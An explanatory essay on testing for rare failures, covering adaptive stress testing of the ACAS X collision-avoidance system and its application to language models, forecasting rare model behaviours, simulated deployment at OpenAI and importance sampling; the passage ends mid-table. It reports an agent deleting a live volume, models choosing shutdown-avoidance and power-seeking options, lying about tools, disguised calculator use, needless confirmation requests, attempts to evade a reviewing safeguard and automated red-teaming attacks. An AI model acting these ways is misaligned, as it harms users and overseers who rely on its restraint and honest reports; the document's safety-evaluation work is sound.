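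Crane's first demand was for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. A "type DELETE to confirm" prompt wouldn't be enough, because an agent can type the word. Confirmation would break scripts that legitimately delete things overnight, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 100,000 is disastrous, the reviewer will see a disastrous one about every 500 days, after approving roughly 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewers are more likely to read the requests if only a few destructive commands need confirmation, but they can still make the same mistake as the agent. A reviewer who also believes that the volume belongs to staging will approve its deletion, much as a remote worker's mistake let a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus. The request should therefore include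 facts from the cloud provider, such as which live services are using the volume, instead of the agent's description of it.

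## Stress testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Engineers who design aircraft collision-avoidance systems need to find dangerous combinations of events before they occur in flight. In stress testing, engineers search for, or create, conditions under which a system fails. Adaptive stress testing automates this with an algorithm that uses the results of earlier simulated attempts to choose the next one. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and used it on a prototype of ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that airliners have carried since 1993.

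### Why random simulation seldom produces a near collision

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. It can later strengthen or reverse the instruction. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots in the same direction. Engineers used a probabilistic model to describe encounters and had a computer calculate the best instruction for each situation, rather than writing every rule by hand.

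The main measure of safety is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Designers can't eliminate these events, because sensors are imperfect, pilots take time to respond, and a system that gave constant warnings would be unusable. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, the estimated chance of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 5,700 with ACAS X and 1 in 4,600 with TCAS.

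Simulating encounters at random is an inefficient way to find the remaining failures, because most of the computing time goes to encounters that end safely. A simulated encounter lasts up to 50 one-second steps, and the pilots' commands can change at each step. If a near collision requires a particular manoeuvre at each of six particular seconds, and each manoeuvre has a 1 in 10 chance, one random run in a million will contain that sequence on average.

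### Letting a search choose the disturbances

Adaptive stress testing treats the simulation as a series of decisions. At each step, the search algorithm chooses the disturbances, which are everything in the simulator that would otherwise be random. In the ACAS X tests, these were the commands of pilots who were not following an instruction. The system under test then responds, the simulator advances one second, and the algorithm chooses again.

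An algorithm that looked only for failures would return absurd ones, since a pilot who steers straight at another aircraft at the last moment can defeat any system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, they maximise the product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

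over all paths that end in a failure. Search algorithms of this type add up rewards instead of multiplying them, so each step's reward is the logarithm of its probability. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and the same path maximises both.

| Point in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed number that is zero or more |
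| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft |

The first version of the reward was minus infinity for every run without a failure. The algorithm couldn't distinguish a miss of 600 feet from a miss of six miles, so it searched almost at random until it found a failure. When the reward includes the miss distance, the algorithm can bring the aircraft closer together step by step.

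This example shows how the parts of the reward work together. Suppose aircraft B is 600 feet above aircraft A and will pass directly over it after three steps. At each step, B's pilot holds altitude (probability 0.8), descends 200 feet (0.1), climbs 200 feet (0.0999) or dives 600 feet (0.0001). If the gap is 300 feet or less after the first step, the system warns A's pilot to descend, and A is 300 feet lower by the end. Later warnings don't help, because A's pilot needs time to respond. If the final gap is less than 100 feet, it counts as a near collision and R_E is 0.

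| B's three moves | Final gap | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold, hold | 600 feet | 0.512 | −600.7 |
| Dive, hold, hold | 300 feet | 0.000064 | −309.7 |
| Hold, descend, descend | 200 feet | 0.008 | −204.8 |
| Hold, hold, dive | 0 feet | 0.000064 | −9.7 |
| Descend, descend, descend | 0 feet | 0.001 | −6.9 |

Three gentle descents have the highest reward, 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9, and are about 16 times as likely as a dive at the last step. If the distance were in miles instead of feet, the penalty for missing would be so small that holding altitude throughout would have the highest reward, and the search would return a harmless flight.

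Over all possible moves, about one random run in 880 ends in a near collision. A designer could reduce this to about one in 7,700 by having the system warn A when the gap is 400 feet after the first step. The earlier warning would prevent the failure with three gentle descents. But the system would then give an early warning in 10% of encounters instead of 0.01%, and nearly all of these warnings would be unnecessary.

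A real encounter has far too many paths to list. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play the board game Go. It builds a tree of the choices tried so far, follows promising branches, and completes each run with random choices. At each point s in the tree, it picks the disturbance x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the average total reward after choosing x, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, and N(s, x) is the number of times the algorithm has tried x there. The second term gives a larger bonus to choices that have rarely been tried. With c = 100, as in these tests, and 100 visits, a disturbance tried four times gets a bonus of 107 and one tried 50 times gets 30. The algorithm therefore picks the less-tried disturbance unless its average reward is at least 77 points lower.

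The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't access, so they couldn't save a simulation halfway and return to it. Instead, the algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm could return to any point by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds. This method requires no knowledge of how the system works internally.

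### What the searches found

For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers took starting positions from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data covering the whole US airspace. For encounters between three, they placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, heading for the centre. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the algorithm for finding near collisions that happened with one system but not the other.

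| Search | Starting positions | Positions with a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| Near collision with ACAS X but not TCAS | 2,700 | 10 |
| Near collision with TCAS but not ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 |

The researchers also compared tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving each method the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none. Each encounter had a fixed starting position and perfect sensors, so this result isn't directly comparable with the rate of 1 in 5,700.

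Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, two aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb, and the reversal came too late. In others, a pilot at first manoeuvred hard against the instruction, or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such flying extremely unlikely. They saw little reason to redesign the system for it, since warning pilots earlier would also produce more unnecessary warnings.

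A more useful discovery involved three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, so an aircraft can receive one message that rules out climbing and another that rules out descending. Normally it stays level while the others fly around it. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and none gained vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this design fault, and the developers of both systems were working on it. The search found it without any information about how the messages worked.

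The comparison with TCAS revealed a drawback of ACAS X's later warnings, which avoid many unnecessary alerts but leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, both aircraft were moving vertically at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS gave no instruction, and they passed safely. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could level off, and a stronger instruction in the same direction then brought them together.

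For each starting position, the algorithm returned its ten best paths. The 27,000 paths in each direction included 28 near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. Lee and colleagues found this reassuring because random simulations had also favoured ACAS X. The near collisions came from 10 starting positions for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. These counts are better evidence than the path counts, since several paths from one position may be slight variations of the same failure. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

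### A failure without a rate

In the first search, the algorithm found a near collision from 18% of the starting positions. That figure doesn't measure how often aircraft would have one, because the algorithm chose the pilots' commands to cause a failure. Lee and colleagues give each path a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10^−18 for the crossing encounter above. A density can help to rank paths within the model, but engineers can't convert it into a number of near collisions per million flights.

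The most likely path to failure may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. A perfect search for the most likely path would return the first kind, although the second happens ten times as often. Engineers need a different calculation to add up the probabilities of all the paths, and failures found by a stress test can help set it up. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use these failures to choose which conditions to sample for such an estimate.

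The estimated rates for ACAS X also varied with the set of encounters and the version of the system. In the 2015 paper, a prototype had 65% fewer near collisions than TCAS over 1.5 million simulated encounters. In the later figures, the reduction ranged from 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

### Failures that a search can miss

In 82 of the first 100 encounters, the algorithm found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say that in each case, either no near collision was possible from the starting position or the search failed to find one. Other researchers had used mathematical proof to check every path, but only for simplified versions of ACAS X, because the full system was too complex.

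A search that has found one kind of failure may keep returning to it. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes this as a general tendency of failure-search methods. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports the same problem in tests of self-driving cars, where the search also found many crashes that no car could have avoided. It changes the reward to address this, but a search that avoids familiar failures still needs a way to tell which failures are of the same kind.

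Even a perfect search can find only the failures that the simulator can produce. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no random errors and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures that required a false altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the instruction. The high-turn-rate failures from the two-aircraft tests never appeared with three aircraft, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how they set up those encounters. The simulator could also exaggerate a danger because it left out the effect of the traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction. These alerts probably make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less common.

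Engineers can make a simulator more realistic by comparing it with recorded flights, but they have the fewest records of rare situations. Estimating the probability of a sharp turn during a fast descent as ten times too high may focus the search on failures that hardly ever happen, while an estimate ten times too low may lead engineers to dismiss a failure that deserves attention.

### From aircraft to cars and language models

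Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), varying the random elements around a simulated car until it crashed. They replaced tree search with a neural network that learned which disturbances to choose. The network found crashes that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulator runs to find them. Generated driving scenes like Waymo's could give such a search more realistic surroundings, but the search would still need the probability of each event in those scenes.

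Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested language models as drivers on a simulated highway. They stopped the simulation at one moment and changed the traffic description given to the model. A search could choose cautious or aggressive instructions, remove up to three of four kinds of sensor data, remove the worked examples, add noise and shuffle the details, for a total of 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, and in the main tests the search was rewarded for making the answers less consistent.

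Across three small models, the five answers included more than two different actions for about 45% of the prompts. A search limited to 60 of the 240 settings found this disagreement at about the same rate. By this measure, 60 settings chosen at random would have done about as well, although Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the partial search was efficient. Unstable answers were so common that searching for them could add little, whereas in the aircraft tests random sampling found nothing. Testing all 240 settings for one traffic situation also takes little computation, so the method would be more valuable with many more possible changes.

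The reward contains no probabilities, so losing all data on speed counts the same as losing all data on lanes, even if one sensor fails far more often. The paper notes that developers could add a penalty for unlikely faults. It also says that the possible wordings come from "a researcher's imagination", so the search can't find a harmful wording that nobody thought to include.

Other searches over text also don't use the probability of an input. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) adds distracting material to questions and prioritises versions that the model often gets wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its search between groups of questions with many failures and groups it has hardly explored, which should help it avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. It works only for questions with known answers, because the program has to detect failures without human help.

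The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers stress testing as one of several methods. It begins with searches for failures and estimates of how often they occur, then covers formal methods that calculate which states a system can reach, and monitoring while the system runs. Engineers need more than one of these methods for a safety case. Anthony Corso, a co-author, told Stanford HAI that searching a whole system for failures was not yet enough for formal approval, and that testing its components separately was a promising next step.

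### Why free text is harder than flight

The aircraft tests depended on a model of how pilots fly. A pilot's command consists of three numbers, for acceleration, vertical speed and turn rate, and years of radar data show how often different values occur. The numbers have a natural order, so engineers can estimate the probability of a turn slightly sharper than any on record. Customers' messages have no such order, and two that are almost the same text, such as "Cancel my flight" and "Don't cancel my flight", can need opposite responses.

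Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, replaced the missing probabilities with those of the language model being tested. They trained a second model to write text that leads the tested model to produce unsafe content, and rewarded it for text to which the tested model assigned a high probability. Their attacks succeeded about five times as often as the best alternative and avoided the gibberish that many automated attacks produce. But the tested model's probability measures how likely that model would be to write the text, which may differ greatly from how likely a user would be to write it. In their tests, the tested model assigned lower probabilities to prompts written by people than to text written by a model.

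A message's probability also falls as it gets longer. If each word has a probability of 1 in 10, a five-word message has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a 20-word message 1 in 10^20. A search for the most likely failure would therefore favour short messages, even if most customers write long ones. Hardy and colleagues divide the logarithm of the probability by the message's length. This removes the bias, but the result no longer measures how often anyone will send the message.

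Agents with open-ended tools face disturbances that nobody has listed. To judge how likely the PocketOS deletion was, for example, a search would need data on how often misplaced access tokens turn up in project files. In *INTENTEST*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that traditional software testing assumes structured inputs and handles ambiguous requests poorly. They stress-test agents by starting from the tools, whose commands have a defined structure, and looking for cases where an agent's actions differ from what the user wanted.

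It is also hard to define how close an agent came to a failure. Two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart are closer to a collision than two that pass six miles apart. An agent that finds a powerful access token but doesn't use it is arguably closer to deleting a database than one that never looked for a token, but a tester can score this only if they already know that the token could be used to delete the database.

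The aircraft method should transfer best to events in an agent's surroundings whose frequency engineers can measure. An airline could measure how often its booking system times out or returns an empty reply, then search for the most likely combination of faults that leads to a wrong refund. In the Princeton tests of customer-service agents, the researchers chose the probability of a tool fault rather than measuring it. Logs can also show how often customers make common requests, but not very rare ones.

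## Forecasting rare behaviour of language models from small tests

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. A kind of query that makes up one in a million will probably be missing from the test but will reach the model thousands of times a day. A stress test doesn't show how often a failure will happen, but developers can collect a sample of users' messages and measure how close each one comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such measurements to forecast the worst failures among far more queries than the sample contained.

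### Three measures of risk

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a model shows a specified behaviour when it answers the query once. If a model refuses a harmful request in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts, a test that tries the request once will almost certainly find no failure. The same is true of a request with an elicitation probability of one in a billion. Comparing the two probabilities shows which request is more likely to cause a failure, even if neither caused one in the test.

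Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries of a deployment. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated steps, with a different probability at each step. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%.

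### Extending a line beyond the test

In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability marks roughly the top 1% of queries and the highest marks the top 0.1%. A deployment of 100,000 queries will typically include one from the top 0.001%, which is beyond anything in the test. Forecasting its elicitation probability requires extending the pattern in the highest test results.

Extending the probabilities themselves soon gives nonsense. If the top 1% of queries reach one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000, the probability has risen a hundredfold. Two more steps of the same size would give 1% and then 100%, and a third would give 10,000%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability into a score:

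score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises whenever p rises, but p stays below 100% however high the score becomes.

They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share of queries above a high score s falls exponentially as s rises:

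ln(share of queries above s) ≈ a × s + b, where a is negative

Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that the top 1/n of queries reach:

s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The highest scores should therefore lie close to a straight line when plotted against ln n. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the size of the deployment.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with training, where a model's error on new text falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. They see taking the worst of a larger number of queries as a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it will hold.

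A straight line in the score means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. In the example, it falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, so the forecast takes off another third at each further step:

| Queries | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
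| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| Top 0.0001% (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast worst-query risk is 1.7%, 170 times the highest probability in the test. For a million queries, it is 6.5%. Adding up the probabilities along the whole line gives about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries. The aggregate risk for a million-query deployment is therefore about 73%, although no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

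Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the top 0.1% had reached 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%. Using ten scores reduces this problem, but the ten highest scores in another sample of 1,000 queries would still give a somewhat different line.

### Accuracy on harmful requests

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 queries on each, intended to obtain harmful information. They then measured how likely four models were to respond with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from each model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write the sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been through the later stages of training.

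The researchers divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of the ten highest.

| Worst-query forecasts | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

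Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were that close. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 powers of ten to 1.3.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even such an error made little practical difference, and in absolute terms the average error was below two percentage points. Still, when a developer receives a forecast of 1.7%, the true probability could well be anywhere from 0.17% to 17%, and values outside that range are far from rare.

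Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. A deployment of n queries has about a 63% chance of including at least one from the top 1/n, so even a perfect estimate of the threshold for that group would be too low in about 63% of cases, rather than the half that Jones and colleagues expect from an unbiased method. By that standard, a method that underestimates in 34% of cases clearly leans towards overestimating the risk.

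The line also forecast aggregate risk better than the log-normal fit did. With 1,000 test queries, its average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit. The difference was largest for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten for the line and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the log-normal fit.

The probability of one fixed sentence can be much lower than the probability of a harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many different words. Angell and colleagues criticise the study for using the first probability as a substitute for the second. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of harmful information. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, their forecasts for the worst query were wrong by a factor of about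 1.5 on average, compared with about three when they assumed that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the worst query in a deployment produced the harmful information more than 50% of the time but no test query had, the forecast also exceeded 50% in three-quarters of cases.

### Choices that an agent might make

Jones and colleagues also tested whether an unusual set of instructions could lead a model to choose a harmful action when no one was trying to misuse it. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. In this test, a "query" is a system prompt, and its elicitation probability is the probability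 that the model picks the harmful option.

The line's forecasts for the worst system prompt were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit, and were too low 24% of the time. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed the model above 50%. On those questions, the average error rose to 14 points for the line and 18 for the log-normal fit. When forecasting how many system prompts would push the model above 50%, the line was wrong by a factor of about 11 and the log-normal fit by a factor of more than 10,000. The line had no clear advantage when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure.

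These results show that the method can work without hostile users, but choosing an option in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for taking the action. PocketOS's agent wrote its deletion command after several earlier steps, so a forecast for such an agent would need an elicitation probability for the whole run.

### A test on real users' messages

Two later studies tested similar forecasts on other data. In one, Angell and colleagues took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, used 30% of the rewordings as a test, and predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. The predictions were close, but this was a mild challenge because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test and contained rewordings of the same requests.

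Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, set a harder test. They used 85,601 messages that the makers of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had marked as toxic. For each message, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to the ten highest of 44 scores and repeated each forecast 200 times with new samples.

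The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with a median of 28 across the models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum's results differ from the earlier ones partly because they used fewer test queries and reported the worst deployment size for each model. The type of message probably mattered too, since Jones and colleagues' queries on each topic all came from one model following one set of instructions. Those queries were probably much more alike than messages from thousands of real people.

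Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is chance variation in the ten highest scores. With the usual way of plotting them, this variation makes the line slightly too steep and the forecast too high, which helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. The second comes from a curve in the true pattern, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of query that is missing from the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

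Straight-line forecasts of other properties of WildChat conversations, such as the length of a reply or a toxicity rating, were usually too high. These properties seem to have a ceiling, and a straight line continues past it.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until its highest scores lie closer to a line, while keeping the forecasting method the same. On the toxic messages, a gentle version of this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts for one small model by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered ordinary questions normally. Earlier attempts with stronger training had left models producing mostly asterisks. A model trained on a risk score can also lower the score without becoming safer, for example by putting the offensive word later in its reply.

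### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they designed their experiments to make this true. The assumption can fail in several ways, some more damaging than others.

The mildest case is a change in how common the risky queries are. Suppose a company releases a model to new users who send every kind of high-risk query ten times as often. Queries that used to be in the top 0.01% are now in the top 0.1%, so the whole line shifts by one step. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for 10,000 queries from 0.2% to 1.7%. A developer can allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many queries as it expects.

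That margin doesn't help if the new queries are of a different kind. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual document format that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case they wouldn't affect its ten highest scores. The line still gives 1.7% for a deployment of 100,000 queries, but that deployment has an 86% chance of including at least one query with the unusual format, which would make the worst-query risk at least 50%. By the rule of three, a test would need about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance of including one.

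This can happen even if the test is a random sample of deployment. The line describes the kinds of query that produced the ten highest scores, and a separate cluster of failures further out need not follow it. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum had models protect a password, and about 0.3% of the messages were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 messages usually contained no such attack, and the forecasts were wrong by nearly two orders of magnitude. When they tested only the mildest kind of message and used the other kinds for deployment, the error grew to nearly four orders of magnitude, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

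Users also adapt to the model. People who want harmful answers try new wordings when old ones fail, and they share the ones that work. The formula for aggregate risk counts each query in the sample once, but someone who finds the query with a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer can send it 100 times and have more than an 80% chance of getting at least one. Ordinary users also give a more capable model harder work and connect it to new tools.

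### Forecasts from real conversations

A developer with access to past conversations can measure how much such changes matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI makes the same measurements on real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

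The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts varied widely in quality:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
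| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became more common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test on deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model.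 But it did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in how people used the model. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, so any difference between the two results had to come from the conversations. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so most of the 21-fold error came from differences between the simulated and real systems.

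Changes in the mix of conversations altered these rates only modestly over a few months, which gives some support to Jones and colleagues' assumption. But this evidence covers only behaviours that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies. A new kind of input that makes up one message in a million could cause severe failures without affecting any of those rates. The data also left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files, where unusual inputs may be more common. Forecasts from older data were less accurate. Those based on conversations that WildChat collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations.

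Because the method counts failures instead of extrapolating from a trend, it can't measure very rare ones. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times. One that occurs once in ten million would still happen 100 times a day, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of producing it.

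Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change things outside the conversation. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' replies, so that an untested agent couldn't damage a live system. The second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool replies. A judge comparing a simulated run with the real one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time when the second model had these sources, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

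OpenAI has since used such simulations for newer models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol and never tried to get around a safeguard that reviews its actions. If every task offered an opportunity to do so, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such attempts at about 1 in 18,000 tasks. A large company's agents could complete that many tasks in a day.

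*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out that simulated deployment can't measure very rare events. The researchers instead look at progressively more severe behaviour and estimate how likely ordinary prompts are to cause it. They applied this method to answers that use extreme amounts of computing resources, in ten open models and two leading commercial ones.

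Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also fit the line to real conversations and keep updating it after release. Each day's traffic would add higher scores, which developers could check against the line. A separate cluster of failures would then appear as a sudden jump. If the queries in that cluster had low elicitation probabilities, developers might see the jump before the cluster caused much harm. If the probabilities were high, the first few queries would probably cause failures before anyone could correct the forecast.

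## Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs by importance sampling

A forecast across many queries starts from the elicitation probability of each query in the test, which is hard to measure when it is very small. The obvious method is plain sampling, in which a tester gives the model the same query n times and counts the failures. If the true probability is p and failures are rare, the count will be about np, give or take √(np). The typical relative error is therefore:

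√(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

To get this down to 10%, a tester has to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p samples:

| Probability of failure | Samples needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion |

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) timed two small language models on a single graphics processor. At those speeds, generating 100 billion texts of ten tokens each would take about 15 years with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and about 160 years with Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters).

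### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing from a distribution in which failures are common and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure, P, is the sum of p(x) over all failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), the probability of x under some other distribution, leaves the sum unchanged:

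P = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) over outputs drawn from q. The tester therefore draws N outputs from q, gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by N.

For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads one time in ten, and we want to know how often six tosses all land heads. The answer is 0.1^6, or one in a million, so estimating it to within 10% with the biased coin would take about 100 million rounds of six tosses. A fair coin gives six heads in one round out of 64, and we give each of those rounds a weight of 0.1^6 / 0.5^6 = 0.000064. In 6,400 rounds we expect about 100 such results, with a total weight of 0.0064, and 0.0064 / 6,400 is one in a million. The error is still about 10%, because both estimates are based on about 100 rounds of six heads.

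The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. If q makes a particular failure 1,000 times as common, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The only condition is that q can produce every failure that p can.

A coin that always lands heads would work even better. Every round would have a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single round would give the answer. In general, the best q produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Nobody can write this q down directly for a language model, because that requires knowing P.

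### How a poor choice of q misleads

Suppose a model's harmful answers to some request come in two kinds, and a tester uses a modified model that greatly favours one of them:

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability, original model | Probability, modified model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins by agreeing | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
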